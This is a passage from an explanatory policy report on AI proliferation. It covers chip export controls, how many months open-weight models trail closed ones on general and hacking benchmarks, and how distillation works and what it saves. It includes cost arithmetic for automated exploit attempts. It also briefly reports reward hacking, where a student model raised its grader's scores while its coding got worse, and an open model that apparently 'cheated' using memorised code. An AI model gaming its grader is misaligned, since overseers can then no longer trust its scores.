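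If the six-to-12-month delay also applied to dangerous abilities, the hosting costs in the table would be a barrier for about a year at most. After that, the export controls would hardly affect anyone who needed only one copy.

### What chip controls still limit

An actor who wants many copies still needs many chips. The Horinger data center has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. If these were actual H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the site could hold about 8,000 copies of GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight. Colossus 2, about 14 times as large, could hold over 110,000. One copy can work on many requests at once, so agents can share a copy, but each agent gets slower as more share it. As scaling01 notes, memory and compute determine both how many instances a country can deploy and how fast they run.

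A thousand attacks like those in the Firefox experiment, each on a different program and costing $1,000, would take about 355,000 chip-hours at the rental price above. A gang with ten H100s would need four years. Horinger could run all thousand at the same time on an eighth of its chips and finish in a day and a half.

Long runs also take chips, though extra time may help less than a better model does. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while GLM-5.2 solved only 39 in six hours. An actor that lacks the chips for much further training could gain more by waiting for the next release than by running its current model for longer.

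Chip controls also do most to preserve a lead measured against the frontier by limiting further training. Published weights give a rival one model, and can save it from repeating the pre-training if it wants to improve that model as Z.ai did. To pre-train a stronger model, the rival still needs a large data center for months, plus compute for experiments beforehand.

These limits offer little protection when the model has to succeed only once, because a single copy is enough. Firefox has about 200 million users, and an attacker with a working exploit for it can use that exploit on any number of them who visit a malicious page. The attacker doesn't need to run the model again, so a shortage of chips doesn't limit the number of victims. A group that wants advice on building a biological weapon also needs the answers only once, and after that its progress depends on materials and laboratory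 skill.

The amount of compute matters more when each victim or target needs separate work. A fraud scheme that holds long, personal conversations with a million people needs compute for every conversation. Mass surveillance and the automation of AI research also use compute continuously, and a government can't do much of either with ten chips.

Breaking into a well-defended network falls somewhere in between. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). When a model succeeds only sometimes, an attacker with more compute can try more often. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 45 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success and, at $1,000 each, would cost $45,000.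 Scarce chips make such an attack slower and more expensive, but a determined gang could still afford it.

Defenders can use the released model too, and those with plenty of chips can run it on much more software. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3, working with Chinese security teams, found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. But defenders also have to fix the flaws and get the fixes to users, and extra chips do little to speed that up. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

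## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

Attackers who can't train a strong model themselves have to wait until someone publishes one. Most measurements from 2026 put this release lag, the $L$ in the formula for the delay, between two and eight months. Much of that spread comes from which test researchers use and how they count the lag.

### How to measure a lag

An open-weight model's release lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach its score on a test and the publication of its own weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the release lag as 64 days.

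The distance to the frontier keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, now scored 368. The 93 days are the closed models' lead on that date, while the 64 days are how long one level of ability took to become downloadable.

Even for a fixed capability, 64 days is only the shortest delay among the abilities that K3.1 Pro added. Let $\tau(s)$ be the date when a closed model first reached score $s$, and suppose that an open-weight model with score $s_1$ comes out on date $t$. An ability that requires only a lower score $s_0$, but that no earlier open-weight model had, arrives after a delay of

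$$t - \tau(s_0) \;\geq\; t - \tau(s_1)$$

because closed models can't have reached the lower score later than the higher one.

In Raschka's figures, for example, Claude Fable 5 reached a score of 323 on June 9. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, only matched closed models from late April, so it must have scored below 323. K3.1 Pro was therefore the first open-weight model to reach 323, unless another did so between those two releases. If K3.1 Pro was first, an ability that appears at 323 took 148 days to become downloadable, more than twice K3.1 Pro's own lag.

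### General ability

Raschka used the same backward-looking method for major open-weight releases since May 2024. Several flagship models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, Kimi K3 by 95, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon's Ergo by 175. Ergo's lag matters little here because anyone could already download the stronger K3.1 Pro when Ergo's weights came out on December 1.

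In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the analysis for models since January 2026 and found that the average lag had grown slightly. The gap in scores was about seven points in the first analysis and eight in the second.

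A one-month difference between such averages is probably too small to establish a trend. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on April 7, 2026, scored 149.94. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.00 eight months earlier. With 0.1 more points, GLM-5.1 would have passed GPT-5 and been matched with a later model, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, making the lag less than five months. That 0.1 points is well within the margin of error on GLM-5.1's score, which runs from 147.6 to 157.1.

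The simple look-back also gives longer lags than Epoch AI's four-month average. Among leading open-weight models from early 2026, the lag is about six months for Kimi K2.5, eight for GLM-5.1 and five for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI presumably counts a match differently, so its average and Raschka's figures aren't directly comparable.

Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It fitted the lag to data from METR, an evaluation group that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

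A US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and combined the results of many tests using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

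$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. This lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. But the method assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model, so a single overall score can hide a large weakness in a particular skill.

### Hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking separately, using two kinds of test. It estimated a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

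The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight need an expert with at least ten years in security, and the other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

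The longer figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the frontier even then.

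AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it can't keep a long plan going, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step. If so, better tools around the model might get it past that step.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who waits for an open-weight model can therefore afford more attempts.

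AISI had earlier found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months, so by its measure the gap has since narrowed. GLM-5.2 performed level with Opus 4.6 in CAISI's cyber tests, which is consistent with AISI's shorter figure.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's hacking index. That doesn't necessarily mean the gap had widened again, because the index combines different tests from AISI's. If the six to seven months are counted back from October, they also include about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's release, since Z.ai published the weights in late August.

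If the release lag for hacking is four to seven months, open-weight releases cut 11 to 14 months from the 18-month delay calculated earlier for a tenfold compute gap with $g = 3$. With $g = 10$, they cut only three to six months. With $g = 50$, chip controls delay the actor by only about six months, so open-weight releases with a seven-month lag wouldn't shorten the delay at all.

### How soon open-weight models approached Mythos Preview

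These lags all compare scores. We can also measure the time from when a model first reaches a level of ability to when someone publishes weights that match it. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because its hacking ability far exceeded that of earlier models. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected organizations (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). AISI counts it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. When AISI published its lag of four to seven months in July, it cautioned that this figure didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

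An open-weight model soon repeated part of the jump on The Last Ones. The UK institute reported that Mythos Preview completed the network in April, the first model to do so. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which completed it in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27, which was 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Open-weight models therefore trailed by less than four months in completing this network at least once.

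Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models, completing the network in one of ten attempts while they completed it in six or seven. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. That might be good enough against an unmonitored network. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but in a real company, the first failed attempts could expose the attacker.

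ExploitBench measures a different part of the job. It gives the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with the patch for each. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and gets partial credit for milestones between reaching the flaw and running arbitrary code on the target.

| Model | First available | ExploitBench score (%) | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
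| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, selected users only | 57.2 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 40.7 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, open weights | 21.4 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | late July, open weights | 32 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | late August, open weights | 54.4 | Z.ai |

GLM-5.3 came within three points of Mythos Preview after a little less than five months, and scored well above GPT-5.5. But Z.ai reported a score of 24.4 for GLM-5.2, three points higher than CAISI measured, so GLM-5.3 might also score slightly lower in CAISI's setup.

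Partial credit can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever running its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Outside testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. They consider it the kind of model Anthropic had expected to follow Mythos Preview. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, says Anthropic's results put the model close to Mythos Preview but not level with it. The Firefox experiment, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded against Firefox but not Chrome, supports that description.

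Simulated attacks run by the security firm Irregular suggest a longer lag. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but that closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Measured from that date, GLM-5.3 was more than eight months behind. Attacks with many dependent stages may be harder for open-weight models than single exploits, as AISI's two kinds of test also suggest.

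### Biology and other abilities

No comparable measurement appears to exist for biological weapons, where a delay might matter most. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but only to test the model's safeguards. It recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

General science tests are a poor substitute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. That might mean open-weight models have almost no lag in scientific knowledge, but multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can help someone whose experiment keeps failing. The lag for that kind of help could be much longer.

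The lag varies from one ability to another. Epoch AI tested how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and found open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones. The lag for a biological capability may therefore differ from the lag for hacking.

### What can distort the figures

A developer's choice of tests can make the lag look very short. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 only two months earlier, so by this measure GLM-5.2 was at most two months behind. CAISI then tested the model on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months older. Developers are unlikely to have trained on a private test's tasks, so PortBench is better evidence than the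 coding tests Z.ai cited.

Memorized material can inflate scores as well. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for a finding the model had already made. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the effect on the lag is uncertain. It could cancel out or favor whichever model had seen more of the code. Memory of the fixes is unlikely to explain the Firefox results, because Mozilla released those versions after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3.

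A test may also be too easy to show a gap. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview range from no difference to a very large one:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, school mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| FrontierScience, olympiad science | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 75.3 | 89.6 |
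| PortBench, rewriting programs | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond, hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench, building attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Both models solve nearly every problem in the two mathematics tests, so a look-back based on those scores would show little or no lag. SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that each suite of tests suits its own period. A suite from 2024 can't distinguish between the best models of 2026, and one designed for 2026 would have been too hard for almost every model in 2024. Long-running indexes have to combine suites from different periods, and part of any apparent trend in the lag may come from how they are combined.

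Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. An attacker with a private copy can make that effort, and can also train the model further. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.2's base model further, the model's score on ExploitBench more than doubled in two months.

A lag measured from public release also starts too late if the ability existed before the public could use it. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Anthropic's first generally available model of the Mythos class, Claude Fable 5, came out 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A lag that starts with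 Fable 5 leaves out those two months, as well as however long Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it.

The full delay is therefore longer than the release lag, but the extra time helps defenders only if they can use the model. Organizations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. When a laboratory keeps a new ability entirely to itself, outside defenders can't use it to prepare, while open-weight developers keep improving their own models.

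## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

A company that doesn't want to wait for open weights can train its own model on the answers of a closed one. This method, called distillation, began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted a model small enough to serve to many users that kept most of a large model's accuracy. They trained the small model on the probabilities the large model assigned to each possible answer, which contain more information than the answers alone. Customers of closed models usually can't get these probabilities.

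### Matching the teacher's probabilities

To choose its next word, a language model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the teacher's score for candidate $i$ is $v_i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, not the training time from the delay formula. It is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher has to complete "The soup is too ..." and has only three candidates:

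| Word | Score | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 6 | 87.9% | 70.5% |
| salty | 4 | 11.9% | 25.9% |
| purple | 0 | 0.2% | 3.5% |

Someone who records only the answer "hot" loses the teacher's ratings of the other two words. Hinton and colleagues point out that we can learn a lot from such ratings about how a model generalizes. In their example, a good model will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake the BMW for a carrot.

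The student therefore trains on the whole list of probabilities. If $q_i$ are the student's own probabilities at the same temperature, training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -T^2 \sum_i p_i \ln q_i \; - \; \lambda \ln q_c$$

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second term applies if the developer knows the correct answer $c$, and $q_c$ is the student's probability for that answer at a temperature of 1. A fairly small weight $\lambda$ generally worked best. A higher temperature weakens the corrections from the first term, so the factor $T^2$ is included to keep the two terms in balance.

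Suppose an untrained student gives each of the three words a probability of one third. At $T = 2$, the first term starts at 4.39 and falls to 2.86 once the student matches the teacher. The first correction raises the score of "hot" and lowers the score of "purple" four times as much as that of "salty". If the student received only the word "hot", the correction would lower both equally. The student would then need many sampled answers to learn that "purple" is less likely than "salty", because at the normal temperature the teacher writes "salty" about one time in eight and "purple" one time in 459.

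In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one number to correct for the missing digit, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits contained enough information about what a 3 looks like.

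### Training on text alone

A commercial API normally returns text, perhaps with the probabilities of a few top candidates for each token. The full information would be a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, which for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models means 151,643 ordinary tokens, at each step of the answer. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the original distillation technique is therefore impossible with API models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, sees no evidence that anyone distilling a closed model has obtained its token probabilities or its full hidden reasoning.

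The developer can still use a weaker method, which is to send questions to the teacher, store the answers and train the student to predict each answer token by token. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, with the teacher's text in place of web pages.

Training on text alone is the weaker method, but it can still work well. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training six smaller models on about 800,000 written examples, although DeepSeek owned R1 and could have used its full probabilities. The paper mentions only ordinary training on text, though Epoch AI has written that the smaller models had access to R1's probabilities. The smaller models' results are therefore relevant to API customers too, but DeepSeek's examples included R1's complete reasoning, which many closed models hide.

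Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can calculate all of its probabilities and use the original distillation method. An open-weight model is therefore a better teacher than an equally capable model available only through an API.

### Four uses of a teacher

CNAS describes four ways to use a teacher model. In two of them, a student model imitates the teacher's answers. The other two use the teacher as an editor and as an examiner. In this table, fine-tuning means the part of post-training in which a model imitates worked examples.

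| Use | What the developer sends | What the teacher returns | Stage of the student's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating examples | A request for tasks, scenarios or solutions | New training text | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Supplying reasoning traces | A hard problem | Step-by-step reasoning and an answer | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Cleaning data | Text the developer already has | A judgment of its quality, or an improved version | Preparation for pre-training and fine-tuning |
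| Grading | The student's attempt at a task | A score | Reinforcement learning |

A developer can target particular skills by choosing which requests to send to the other model. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba did this when it prepared Qwen2.5, using its own older models to write new material on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, then filtering the results with other models.

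A reasoning trace gives a student model much more to imitate than a final answer does. The answer to one of DeepSeek's sample problems is 12, which alone would teach a student model almost nothing about solving the next problem. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's training set average about 6,100 tokens, most of them reasoning. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several attempts and kept only the correct ones. A developer using someone else's API can filter the same way if it can check the answers.

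Cleaning can improve a very large dataset while producing little or no new text. Alibaba used its older models to score possible training text for Qwen2.5 and sort it by subject. The text contained too much e-commerce, social media and entertainment, so Alibaba cut back on those and used more text about science and technology. A distiller could use a stronger closed model for the same work. In Interconnects' view, most distillation is of this rather benign kind, in which a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones.

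Grading a model's answers requires a strong teacher model only when the task is hard to check. CNAS contrasts confirming that 1 + 2 = 3, which any program can do, with converting an entire codebase to another programming language, where the grader has to judge whether every connected feature still works. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Interconnects doubts that those grades fed directly into a training run, because DeepSeek had spread its requests across so many accounts.

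A student model can also learn to raise its grader's scores without getting better at the task. When DeepSeek used a model to judge how helpful answers were, the student's scores rose while its performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

Interconnects reports many cases in which training on a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and describes choosing and combining those outputs as a research problem. A laboratory with experienced engineers therefore gets more from the same access than a small group would.

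### Why reinforcement learning limits copying

In reinforcement learning, the student improves by trying problems itself. DeepSeek's method has the model write 16 answers to each question. For a mathematics problem, a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. DeepSeek gave equal weight to a second reward, for following the required format, which this example leaves out. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

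$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets $A_i = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the correct answers and less likely to produce the wrong ones.

A teacher's answers can't replace the student's own attempts, because the method corrects the student's usual mistakes and a teacher's answers don't contain them. The attempts also go out of date as the student improves, so it has to keep writing new ones. To train R1-Zero, the first version of R1, DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI inferred from DeepSeek's charts, that is about 21 billion tokens, five times as much text as DeepSeek used to train R1's students.

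Interconnects writes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that generation took only about half of the FLOP for R1. Its share of chip time is probably larger, because a model writes an answer one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently than processing finished text. The R1-Zero run took 101,000 hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

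A teacher can still make reinforcement learning faster. If a student attempts a question 16 times and always fails, every attempt gets the same reward and the student learns nothing from the question. A student that succeeds on 1% of attempts will get at least one correct answer on only 15% of its questions. If it first imitates a teacher's reasoning and its success rate rises to 20%, that share rises to 97%. CNAS similarly says that a fine-tuned model can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones.

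DeepSeek showed that a reasoning model can be trained without a teacher model's reasoning traces. It trained R1-Zero directly from its pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final R1 did start from a few thousand worked examples, but DeepSeek made them by having people and another of its models rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning.

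In January 2025, media outlets reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues write that the training data for R1's base model consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

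To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. This is good evidence that reasoning can develop without a teacher's traces, although 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's score. Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on two other small models, which hardly improved on AIME, but the method worked much better with larger models.

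A laboratory with a strong base model and enough chips could therefore keep improving its reasoning models if it lost access to American ones, though probably more slowly. A teacher model's answers alone can't make up for a shortage of chips.

### Why cheap distillation needs a free base model

One of R1's students has 32 billion parameters. Its training set was about 4 billion tokens, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, one pass through it took

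$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.7 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about 5,000 times less than the $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. DeepSeek went through the data two or three times, which reduces the ratio to about 2,000.

But the student wasn't a blank model. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-32B, and Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens:

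$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

With H100s at the price and efficiency assumed earlier for GLM-5, the costs compare as follows:

| Training | FLOP | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter base model | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.4 million | $6.8 million |
| One pass through the 4 billion tokens | $7.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 540 | $1,500 |
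| All of R1's training, for comparison | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.8 million | $7.9 million |

If DeepSeek had needed to pre-train the student as well, the total would have been only about 14% less than the estimate of $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for R1. Even that saving may not be real, because Epoch AI's early estimate of R1's reinforcement learning guessed that each step used 65,536 answers, and DeepSeek later gave the number as 512. If the $4 \times 10^{24}$ figure still relies on that guess, R1's true total is closer to the $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of its pre-training, and training the student from scratch would have taken slightly more compute than training the teacher.

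Distillation took so little compute because Alibaba had published its base model under a license that lets anyone use and modify it. The student scored below R1 on all five reasoning tests that DeepSeek reported for it, so the ratio of 5,000 isn't the multiplier $m$ in the delay formula.

Open-weight releases and distillation reinforce each other. A published base model gives the distiller a capable student model, which matters most to a small group with a rented server that could never pre-train its own. Such a group could spend more on the teacher's answers than on the training. At the early 2025 prices that Epoch AI cites, 4 billion tokens of output would have cost about $9,000 from R1 and $240,000 from OpenAI's o1, whose price also covered reasoning that the customer couldn't read.

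CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities into its own model, others can freely distill from that model. A closed provider can't prevent this by cutting off the first developer if that developer has already published its model's weights.

### Using the provider's chips

Creating DeepSeek's 800,000 examples took about 5,000 chip-hours, about nine times the 540 chip-hours needed for one pass of training on them. This is partly because DeepSeek discarded the wrong answers. A developer that buys similar answers through an API uses the provider's chips to generate them, so those chips don't have to be exported.

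Larger projects use much more compute to generate training data. Researchers spent millions of chip-hours on this for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, according to Interconnects. By comparison, DeepSeek's pre-training run for R1's base model took about 2.7 million chip-hours. Interconnects argues that API access is one of the few ways for a lab with more money than chips to get more compute, and that it is far easier to arrange than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

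The provider's chips run only the provider's models, however, so the student's developer has to supply the compute for the student's own attempts. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, for example, built its Composer 2 model on the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from that base, and the rest came from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor again started from Kimi K2.5, pre-trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its own software, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If Cursor's proportions are typical, a laboratory that gets its base model for free may still need three times as much compute as the base took to train.

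## How much compute and time distillation saves

In the delay formula, the multiplier $m$ represents how much training compute distillation saves. Measuring it directly would require training two models to equal ability, one with a teacher and one without, and dividing the second model's training compute by the first's. No one appears to have done this for a frontier model. Smaller and less direct studies suggest an $m$ of roughly two to six for broad ability. It can be far higher for a single narrow skill, and close to one, meaning almost no saving, for a student model that is already good.

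### Students of DeepSeek-R1

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute. It first considered the smaller Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. These models needed several times less pre-training compute than usual to reach their scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they needed at least a hundred times less.

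| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Scores fall as the students shrink, but much faster on some tests than on others. The 7-billion-parameter student comes within five points of R1 on MATH. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%, it keeps only about half of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest student keeps about a fifth.

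Part of this difference comes from the tests. R1 gets almost everything right on MATH, so a much weaker student can still score close to it. On AIME, a harder mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter student scores 24 points below R1. The students also learned to reason at length, which few models of their size did at the time. Some of the apparent saving may therefore come from this longer reasoning, which a laboratory can also develop through reinforcement learning without a teacher.

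Epoch AI then looked for savings that hold across many tests. Olmo 3, the open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the training compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because distillation was only one part of the training recipe. That figure also excludes the millions of chip-hours used to generate Olmo 3's synthetic data.

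OpenAI's "mini" models are weaker evidence. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, which probably isn't enough to close a tenfold gap. It expects much larger savings for anyone who wants only a specific skill.

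### Experiments with smaller models

Apertus is an open language model from Swiss universities, and its developers published the resources each stage of distillation used. In *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) ran 1.7 trillion tokens through the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. They stored the model's 256 highest probabilities for each token, then trained three smaller student models to match them.

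| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 8-billion-parameter teacher | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 100% |
| Calculating the teacher's probabilities | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.8% |
| Training the 0.5-billion-parameter student | $0.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.5% |
| Training the 1.5-billion-parameter student | $0.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.2% |
| Training the 4-billion-parameter student | $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 5.4% |

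Training all three students and computing the stored probabilities together took about 12% as much compute as training the teacher. But the students are weaker. The largest averages 61.5 on six simple tests of reasoning and language, compared with the teacher's 65.0, and the students share the teacher's weakness in mathematics.

SmolLM3-3B is a fairer comparison because its ability is similar. Its developers trained it in the ordinary way, and it averages 60.9 on the same tests. Training took $9.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which is 2.9 times as much as the largest Apertus student took if we count the compute for the teacher's probabilities, and five times as much if we don't. Some of this difference may not be due to the teacher, because Panferov and colleagues used only the best-filtered part of the Apertus training text, and developers often train small models for longer than is efficient because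 small models are cheaper to run. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, which an ordinary API doesn't provide.

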